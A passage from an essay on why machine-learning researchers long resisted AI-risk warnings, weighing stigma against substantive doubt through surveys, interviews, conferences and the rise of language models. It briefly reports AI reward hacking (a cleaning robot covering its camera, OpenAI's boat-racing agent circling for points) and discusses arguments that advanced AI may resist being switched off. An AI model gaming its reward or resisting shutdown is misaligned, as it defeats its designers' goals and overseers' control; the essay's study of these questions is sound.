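Alexander was puzzled that people could accept so much of the argument and still not make it a priority. He compared them to people who agree that they should give their spare money to the poor but don't, because it would be a lot of work and make them "look really weird". That may explain how researchers behaved in public, but on a confidential form they could have called the problem valuable without looking weird to anyone. Most of them probably meant their answers. Years of hearing colleagues dismiss the subject could still have shaped their sincere beliefs, and confidentiality can't remove that influence.

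Grace and colleagues also described the intelligence explosion in neutral words. They asked how likely it was that, once AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half the respondents thought this argument was probably wrong, 29% thought it was probably right, and the rest gave it about an even chance. (Alexander thought the question had used the phrase "intelligence explosion", but it hadn't.)

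Researchers were much more willing to accept the argument about badly chosen goals than the argument about runaway improvement, even though both came from the same circles. This suggests that they were judging the content. However, Grace and colleagues attributed the argument about goals to Russell and the one about runaway improvement only to "some people", which could also have contributed to the gap.

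The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 12% wanted a lower one. But the survey's definition of safety research included making systems easier to interpret, checking programs formally and studying policy, as well as existential risk, so someone could support it without worrying about extinction. *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics* describes a later survey of machine-learning researchers in which 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority, but that survey's definition was about making systems more robust and trustworthy.

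One result supports Rob Bensinger's suggestion that researchers didn't know what their colleagues thought. When asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when such machines would exist, more than half answered "not much". But their forecasts varied enormously. A few were almost certain that the machines would arrive by 2035, while others gave them no more than a 20% chance by 2100. The question covered only dates, but researchers who misjudge what their colleagues think about timing may well misjudge what they think about danger too.

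### What researchers thought other people got wrong

Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 researchers who answered, 74 also described the most important misunderstandings in their own words. AI Impacts sorted these descriptions into categories, and some fit more than one. The table shows the eight largest named categories.

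| Misunderstanding | Respondents | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away general AI is at the current rate | 13 | 18% |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 | 15% |
| Overestimating what AI can already do | 10 | 14% |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 | 12% |
| Expecting machines to make people obsolete | 7 | 9% |
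| Being overly influenced by fiction | 7 | 9% |
| Expecting AI to be humanlike or sentient | 6 | 8% |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 | 7% |

Grace (2017) read all the answers and thought the three categories about distance and current abilities expressed basically the same view. In Grace's paraphrase, AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large part of what it can do, it often fails at slight variations on them, and nobody knows how to make it general. Together these categories make up almost a third of the classified answers, and no other complaint is nearly as common.

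Researchers privately gave the same objections that Ng and Etzioni made in public. Only seven answers mention fiction. None of the named categories is about Kurzweil, LessWrong or life extension, although respondents who despised singularitarians could have said so without risk.

The question was a poor measure of stigma, though, because it concerned what other people misunderstood about AI. A researcher who avoided the subject out of embarrassment would not have described that as a public misunderstanding. The question was also very broad. As Grace pointed out, "people's concerns" could mean Russell's argument about objectives or reporters' worries about "killer sex robots", and those probably involve different mistakes.

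Grace, who shared Russell's concern, took the criticism seriously. Machine-learning researchers who thought Grace was wrong about the state of their own field were very likely right, so Grace tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than it had seemed. But Grace also suspected that many respondents thought nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, and so assumed that worried people expected dangerous AI soon. Researchers could have misread Muehlhauser and Bostrom in this way, for example, though both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did.

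### The forecasts and what happened

Researchers who said that general AI was far away were making a forecast. Most such forecasts in the 2016 survey still can't be checked, but respondents also predicted when machines would manage 32 narrower tasks, two of them mathematical.

One task was to do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. The other was to come up with and prove, routinely and without help, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Researchers asked for a date gave even odds of success on the Putnam within 35 years, or by about 2051, and on the theorems within 50 years, or by about 2066. Those asked for a probability gave each task a 5% chance of being achieved within ten years. Only 45 people answered about the Putnam and 31 about theorems.

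The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. Students sat the exam on 6 December 2025, and Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the best student scored 110 points out of 120 and the median score was 2. Eight full solutions are worth 80 points, so the program would have lost to the best students within the exam time. The survey did not mention a time limit, however, and with a few more hours the program beat every student.

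Research mathematics followed within a year. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett 2026) reported that in June 2026 the best model answered six or seven out of ten research-level problems correctly. In October OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. By early December Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists reports of the proof, which is also in Lean.

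The survey's task included choosing the theorems, and people still do much of that. In January 2026 Axiom said that humans usually pose the problems and machines find the proofs. But machines could find publishable proofs about forty years before the date by which the researchers had given even odds of the task being achieved.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the survey's 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, close to the nine or so implied by the researchers' answers. He calculated that their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers would have done worse if they had expected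 every task either 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later.

Some of the researchers' forecasts were too optimistic. They gave even odds that a machine would beat the best human players at new levels of *Angry Birds* within four years, and the same odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within five and a half. Levermore judged that neither had happened by 2023. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

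This mixture looks like honest error. Researchers who were understating AI's progress to avoid sounding like Kurzweil would have had little reason to exaggerate how soon it could fold laundry, and predicting success in a student mathematics contest would not have hurt anyone's reputation in 2016. The missed forecasts show that people who build AI systems can sincerely expect an ability to be decades away when it is less than ten years away. This weakens the claim that the field was right to call concern about AI risk premature, but it doesn't show that researchers had a hidden reason for saying so.

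A third of the respondents said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when human-level AI would arrive, so their views could be sincere without being carefully considered. If embarrassment kept them from discussing the question, stigma could have contributed to an honest mistake.

The researchers also had less reason to relax than their median dates suggest. Those who named dates for the theorems gave a 10% chance within ten years. The respondents as a whole gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, by 2025. Someone who believed these figures could reasonably have expected the danger to be far off, but not with enough confidence to ignore it.

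### Eight readings for machine-learning researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave eight introductions to AI safety, including essays and recorded talks, to a small group of researchers chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. About 28 people rated each piece on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. If researchers cared a great deal about who was speaking, they should have preferred some authors' warnings to others.

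The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, about how AI systems change as they grow. A talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman, the language-model researcher, came next. Russell's 2014 essay, quoted in the 2016 survey, ranked in the middle, as did a piece by John Schulman of OpenAI. The least popular was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra was only slightly more popular. People who already worried about AI generally admired both.

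In their comments, the researchers asked for evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Wanting to hear from AI researchers fits the social explanation, because it is about who is speaking, while wanting evidence fits the substantive one.

The ratings can't separate these preferences because author, style and content all varied together. Steinhardt was a colleague who wrote technically and made few claims about existential risk, while Carlsmith was an outsider who argued philosophically for a frightening conclusion. A researcher who cared about any one of these differences would have preferred Steinhardt.

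Standing in the field alone doesn't explain two of the rankings. Gates was not an AI researcher and spent the talk on the dangers of advanced AI, but ranked near the top. Russell, one of the field's best-known figures, ranked only in the middle. The raters knew that Gates was running the study and may have been polite, although they criticised the talk freely in their comments. They also rated how much they liked each piece, not whether it had changed their minds, and a reader can like an essay because it requires nothing difficult of them.

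### Researchers who had not met the argument

Some researchers may have been unworried because they had never heard the warning properly explained, rather than because they disliked the people giving it or had found a flaw in it. If so, many of them would change their minds after a good explanation, whoever gave it.

Gates had tried something similar earlier in 2022, in long interviews with 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS (as NIPS was by then called) or ICML. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Eight years after *Superintelligence* was published, 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the name most specialists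 used for the problem.

The interviewees were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Those who disagreed said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that testing would catch failures before a system's release, or that designers would simply not give a machine such an objective. LeCun had made much the same points to Russell in 2019. Some who had no interest in working on alignment said they had other priorities or would need to see examples in existing systems. These are ordinary technical and practical objections, though people are unlikely to tell an interviewer who cares about the risk that they find the subject embarrassing.

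Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees who responded to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. If one conversation could do that, many of them can't have held firm, well-considered views beforehand. But a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean more worry, and the study had no comparison group of researchers who talked to Gates for an hour about something else.

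In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used 42 of the interviews to write a survey about researchers' objections and emailed it to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS conference authors. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academic researchers, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

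The most important of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the specialists' name for the reasoning behind Omohundro's chess robot. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of the term or knew nothing about it beyond the name. The detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well, though Field's summary gives this as the share who had heard of it. A third of respondents had no real knowledge of the alignment problem.

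Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

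That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Safety researchers know the terms of their own field and were much more worried than everyone else, so ten or so of them in the sample could produce much of a correlation this small. The concern may also come before the knowledge, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

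Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although far fewer knew the specialist term for this. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who couldn't have defined scalable oversight.

Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four texts to test whether reading it would change their mind. The texts were an excerpt from the same Russell essay, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents found Russell's the most convincing, and concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish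 from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

One reader complained that forecasting AI from rapid growth in computing was "the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that a singularitarian's reputation still mattered, since Kurzweil's name was evidently enough to make an argument look bad to this reader. But the reader also gave a technical reason, that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons wouldn't automatically be intelligent. Kurzweil had accepted that hardware was not enough, so the reader was condemning a cruder argument than Kurzweil's.

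Unfamiliarity seems to matter more outside the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a Harvard University talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, so the results can't show how a typical AI researcher would react. They do show that newcomers can find the argument persuasive at an event about a book by the person most closely associated with LessWrong.

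Researchers' unfamiliarity with the argument also needs explaining. Their colleagues might have thought it disreputable and never mentioned it, as Krueger believes. Some researchers might have heard a one-sentence version, decided it was premature and reasonably read no further. Others might have been working on other things, such as image classifiers, and never come across it. Explaining the argument to these researchers would show what they thought of it, but not why they hadn't known it before.

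### The experiment nobody has run

A better test would keep the text the same and change only the author's name. At the time, a reader of Gates and Burns's results suggested showing researchers one of the unpopular essays under the name of someone they respected. Gates agreed that the author's standing was probably important but lacked the money, time and access to researchers to test it. Nobody appears to have run the experiment on AI researchers since.

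It would not be hard to design an experiment testing whether Yudkowsky's name makes researchers rate an argument lower. The experimenters could randomly attribute Russell's paragraph about objectives to Russell, Yudkowsky, or an unknown engineer. The engineer is needed because researchers might rate the paragraph lower under Yudkowsky's name than under Russell's simply because Russell is an expert. If they also rated it lower under Yudkowsky's name than under the engineer's, the difference would be due at least partly to Yudkowsky's name itself.

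Even that result could come from a fair judgement of Yudkowsky's record. To separate stigma from reasonable distrust of the source, the experimenters could ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises as well as whether it is true. A sensible reader might use the author's name to judge the premises, but it has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows from them. The experimenters could also ask whether respondents would be willing to present the argument at a departmental seminar. Someone who thought it was sound but wouldn't be seen presenting it would be showing the kind of fear that Krueger describes.

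The experimenters would have to keep every word the same, because small changes in wording can greatly affect answers for reasons unrelated to stigma. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The questions mean nearly the same thing, but the researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations. If "Singularity" and "advanced AI" produced different answers, that alone wouldn't show that researchers were embarrassed by the word "Singularity".

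The experiment would also need many participants. If 70% called the problem important with Russell's name on it, detecting a fall to 50% under another name would take about 90 people per version by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 350 per version, which is as many as answered the whole 2016 survey.

Other researchers have run similar experiments on the public, with mixed results. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies that were randomly labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled. The messages were equally persuasive in all three cases. According to a 2025 version of the paper, they chose policies on which people had weak opinions to give the labels the best chance of making a difference.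 *Label Over Logic?* (2026), however, reports that similar labels biased people's judgements of fallacious arguments, even among participants who knew a lot about computers and AI. Neither experiment involved an author with a bad reputation, so neither shows how a name like Yudkowsky's would affect a machine-learning researcher.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about risks to jobs and children did best. The test varied the risk but not the author. The results suggest that the subject of extinction puts many people off, which would make the warning unpopular even if nobody had ever connected it with immortality or LessWrong.

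An experiment run now would also measure current reputations. Someone who reads Yudkowsky's name in 2026 may think of a book they have seen in shops, and Russell has been one of the best-known people warning about AI for a decade. The most useful people to test would have been researchers who saw both names in 2010, when they would have known Russell from their textbook and Yudkowsky, if at all, from his website.

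## What changed researchers' minds after 2013

From 2012 onwards, the people who worried about AI changed how they presented the warning. They dropped the word "singularity", well-known professors began to speak up, and researchers began testing some of the concerns in experiments. Powerful language models came several years later, so the timing gives a rough test of the rival explanations. Researchers who had rejected the warning because of its associations would be expected to warm to it once those associations changed, even though AI was still weak, while those who thought dangerous AI was too far off would be expected to change their minds only after AI improved.

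### New names

In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had co-founded, acquired the Singularity Summit. Because of the deal, the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It chose a bland name partly to avoid embarrassing researchers, who had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI 2013).

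The institute was also moving away from publicity. It passed its work on rationality to a separate organisation. Michael Anissimov, who had told a blog reader in 2006 that everyone there was "horribly afraid", left in January 2013 because of the Summit deal and changes to the public communications strategy, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013). The institute's mission stayed the same, but its new website featured research prominently on the home page, reflecting what MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

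The new name doesn't seem to have helped much by itself, since Open Philanthropy still thought in 2016 that some researchers avoided safety work for fear of being associated with the institute.

Nick Bostrom made a similar change in vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He complained that people had used "singularity" in many different senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He wrote about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead, and said the case for taking them seriously did not depend on extending growth curves. Clarity was a good enough reason to drop the word, since Yudkowsky had distinguished three conflicting meanings in 2007. But Bostrom was also well aware of the subject's reputation, and told The New Yorker that it had traditionally belonged to "cranks" and that academics did not want to be confused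 with "flaky, crackpot type of things".

Nick Bostrom had not given up transhumanism. He paid the company Alcor to preserve his body in liquid nitrogen after his death, and wore an anklet engraved with its contact details. Journalists did not always follow his choice of words. *Pacific Standard* headlined its review of his book *Superintelligence* "The Singularity Could Destroy Us All".

No one has tested how researchers respond to the same argument under different authors' names, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* comes close to such an experiment. Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's former director of research, thought Yudkowsky had already expressed all its main ideas. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) said that Yudkowsky generally wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to feel they belonged to an exclusive club, while Bostrom presented closely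 related ideas to a sober, grown-up audience. Goertzel had no wish to promote the argument, since he thought both men often treated proof that disaster was possible as if it showed that disaster was likely.

If Goertzel was right, AI researchers paid far more attention to these ideas when they came from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, which supports the social explanation. But Goertzel also said that Yudkowsky had never written a single document as thorough as *Superintelligence*, so researchers were reading a better version of the argument. Many of them still rejected it, often by calling it philosophy.

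### Russell, Puerto Rico and the open letter

Stuart Russell was already an established AI researcher when he began speaking publicly about AI risk in 2013, at a panel during one of the field's main conferences. By early 2014 he was advising the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). That April he published a warning with Stephen Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

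David Krueger expected Stuart Russell's warning to end the claim that no serious researcher was worried. Instead, deep-learning researchers around Krueger dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" person, after "good old-fashioned AI", an approach that relied on logic and hand-written rules. They were again discounting a warning because of who gave it, but this time the reason was a rivalry within AI, not ties to immortality or LessWrong. Their dismissal may also have been partly a technical judgement, since Russell reasoned about machines that pursue an explicit objective, and an image classifier in 2013 didn't obviously do that.

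Advocates believed it mattered who made the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander valued *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on AI risk, partly as "crystallized proof" that top scientists took the subject seriously. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he judged it better for this purpose than Bostrom's book because it was more recent and Russell was a computer scientist.

The largest effort to bring in respected researchers came in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by Tegmark, invited about 80 people to Puerto Rico. The organising committee included Russell, Norvig and the founders of DeepMind, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Tegmark told The New Yorker that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The organisers kept out journalists and forbade attendees to repeat what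 others had said without permission.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) reproduces the programme, most of which concerned economics, law and how people might build human-level AI. One afternoon session asked whether the intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Selman, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke, and Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg and Murray Shanahan. The organisers had placed people from the old singularitarian and rationalist circles among professors and executives, in a programme that gave people other reasons to attend.

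*2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015) reports that almost everyone at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference had signed an open letter by the end. Elon Musk then gave $10 million. Nearly 300 groups applied for grants, and 37 of them shared about $7 million in the first round. Researchers had a financial reason to apply whether or not they were worried about AI risk, but those who thought the subject disgraceful would have been unlikely to apply.

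The letter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mildly worded. Its signatories wanted research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni signed it.

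CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) names Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser among the first 70 or so signatories, which suggests that researchers were willing to be publicly associated with people from LessWrong. However, a signature shows little about whether someone accepted the warning about AI risk, because almost any engineer wants machines to do what people want. Etzioni signed, and the following year he used his survey to argue that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

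Support from established AI researchers did not end the insults. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, who ran the technology think tank ITIF, described the new interest in AI safety as "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called this bizarre. Atkinson evidently thought the warning itself was hostile to technology. He was not reacting to a strange subculture, since Russell had spent a career building AI.

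Alexander attended a second large meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he described it as partly a "coming-out party" for the field. The audience warmly received a talk about "breaking the taboo", whose speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his interest from his professor. The story is second-hand, and the conference's rules kept it anonymous, but it is more specific than most claims about fear for one's career. Rob Bensinger suspected that worried researchers were each waiting for others to speak. If so, applause from colleagues could make them more willing to voice concerns they already had.

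The shift in opinion by 2015 came partly from more respectable supporters and partly from progress in AI itself. Selman remembered the mood of the 2009 panel as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Between that panel and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, deep learning transformed speech recognition, translation and computer vision. Russell told The New Yorker that nearly everyone he talked to had seen progress they did not expect.

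In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, said that teaching machines to describe pictures would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that captioned one photograph "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio was unimpressed and said the program did not understand what it saw. Tom Mitchell, who had served on the 2009 panel, was more impressed by the field's progress. Twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew, but he no longer felt that way.

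### The warning as a set of experiments

Researchers who accepted Russell's argument still needed something to work on. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which they described five problems with ordinary learning systems. They used the example of a robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer and its objective doesn't mention vases.
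- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that were safe in the office where it trained may be dangerous in a factory.

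The vase example illustrates, on a smaller scale, the same problem as the river in Russell's argument about incomplete objectives. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) link the problem of side effects to Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips, and the problem of oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. But a student could study either problem in a simulation and publish measured results.

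In December 2016 OpenAI described a vivid case of reward hacking by a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the program for scoring points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Sceptics could no longer say that machines with badly chosen goals existed only in thought experiments, though the harm in this case was trivial compared with human extinction.

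The six researchers deliberately left extinction out of *Concrete Problems*. They mentioned superintelligent machines only briefly, and argued that people could discuss accidents productively without them. It is hard to tell whether the paper succeeded for substantive or social reasons, because it offered problems that researchers could test and that no longer sounded like science fiction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the number published each year had grown since 2016. This growth did not mean that the field had accepted the early warnings about AI risk. They sorted the papers by type of risk. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which included work on whether machines would accept correction. The review covered little forum writing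 or work released without peer review, so it undercounts the researchers who were most worried. Even so, most peer-reviewed safety research addressed problems that engineers would have recognised without knowing Omohundro's work.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. (This was the same Krueger who had argued with Bengio's laboratory.) The earlier agendas they reviewed included *Concrete Problems* and one from MIRI. They suggested four reasons why technical writing on the subject was so scarce:

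- The problem involves too many people, now and in the future, for one researcher to take on.
- Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most relevant research also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to use as examples.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational news stories had put some academics off.

Only the last of these reasons is about stigma, and Critch and Krueger attribute it to films and newspapers rather than singularitarians. They did not measure how much each reason mattered. But they wanted the field to discuss extinction openly and could have blamed embarrassment for all of the silence, yet they gave other reasons too. They also described 29 areas of existing research that might help, so they thought researchers could make the topic technical without leaving out the danger.

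### What language models changed

Early language models did not frighten many researchers. In 2019 OpenAI developed GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, and invited people from universities and companies to a dinner to discuss its implications. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, went for Google because he thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable and wanted to argue against it. He was right that GPT-2 was harmless, but in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* he says he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to do damage and the people who worried about its successors had been right. His October 2025 keynote at a conference for language-model researchers, published as *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), was about the harms and serious potential risks of their work.

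Hinton's change of mind was far more public, though he had already accepted much of the argument. At the Royal Society in 2015 he told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". When The New Yorker's reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, he answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. He said he kept working on it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

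In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. According to Fortune (2023), he said he had recently changed his view of how well AI systems could reason. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer thought so. He also said that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it almost immediately by exchanging numbers, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words.

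So Hinton did not need Bostrom or anyone else to convince him in 2023 that a more intelligent machine would be hard to control. He had mainly changed his mind about when such a machine would arrive, which is what the substantive explanation predicts for someone who had thought the worry was premature.

Bengio had also accepted years earlier that the concern was valid. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might arrive within a few years or decades. He has also written that researchers find it psychologically hard to accept that their life's work might be harmful. That is a social reason of a kind, but it would have made the warning unwelcome no matter who gave it.

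Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He saw the same language models they did and heard the warning from both men, whom he had known for decades, but he still thought fears of extinction were absurd. He believed that language models lacked any real understanding of the physical world and would not lead to human-level AI. If the warning had lacked only a respectable messenger, LeCun should have been among the easiest people to persuade. The three men's opinions of the danger in 2023 were consistent with their opinions of the models, although three people are too few to prove much.

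On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2015 open letter had attracted famous signatures by leaving out extinction, which was the sole subject of the 2023 statement.

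It is very hard to separate the new messengers' influence on other researchers in 2023 from that of the technology itself. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. The open letter calling for a pause came a week later, Hinton's resignation became public at the start of May, and the statement followed later that month. A researcher who began to worry that summer had probably tried GPT-4 and read about Hinton within a few weeks of each other. Being able to talk to the machine Hinton was worried about made his warning easier to believe, and his warning made the machine seem more alarming.

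The order of events offers some evidence that better AI was the main cause, and famous converts seem to have spread its effect. Russell, who had impeccable credentials, had given much the same warning for ten years without producing anything like the statement, and the most influential new messengers were themselves reacting to better AI. Someone who favours the social explanation can reply that Russell was never a deep learning insider, and that researchers were waiting to hear from one, such as Hinton.

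Language models also weakened part of the original case. A LessWrong post from December 2024 is titled *LLMs have almost completely negated the original reasons people had to believe in "AI Risk"*. Early writers had worried about how to tell a machine what people want, and a language model can usually work out what someone means from an ordinary request. This does not remove the danger, because a model can identify what people want without acting on it. But it does mean that the concern researchers developed in 2023 did not fully vindicate the Singularity Institute.

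### The later surveys

Surveys give a better idea of how the views of less famous researchers changed. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and again in the autumn of 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
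| Share wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

The share of surveyed researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, but hardly at all in the following year. Most of the change therefore came before ChatGPT and before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm. During that period, safety research was becoming an ordinary technical subject and AI was steadily improving, and the surveys can't show which mattered more. The forecast date, by contrast, barely changed for six years, then became thirteen years earlier in a single year, after researchers had seen what the new language models could do.

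The median estimate of the chance of a disaster such as human extinction did not change. It was already 5% in 2016, when few people in the field would have said so in public. The 2023 statement may therefore reflect researchers saying what they already thought as much as a change in their views. A 5% risk also becomes more urgent if it may arrive thirteen years sooner.

The surveys used different samples, and most of the people invited did not reply. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 20,000 researchers and got 2,778 answers, or roughly one in seven. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had other complaints. Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to answer because some questions told respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed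 the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' support from funders connected with effective altruism had influenced the survey's questions. Katja Grace replied that little could be done about that criticism. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she said, and mentioned that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will cause extinction. The funding is a fair reason to read the questions closely, but anyone can do so, and Dietterich's complaint about their wording doesn't depend on who paid for the survey.

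### "Doomers"

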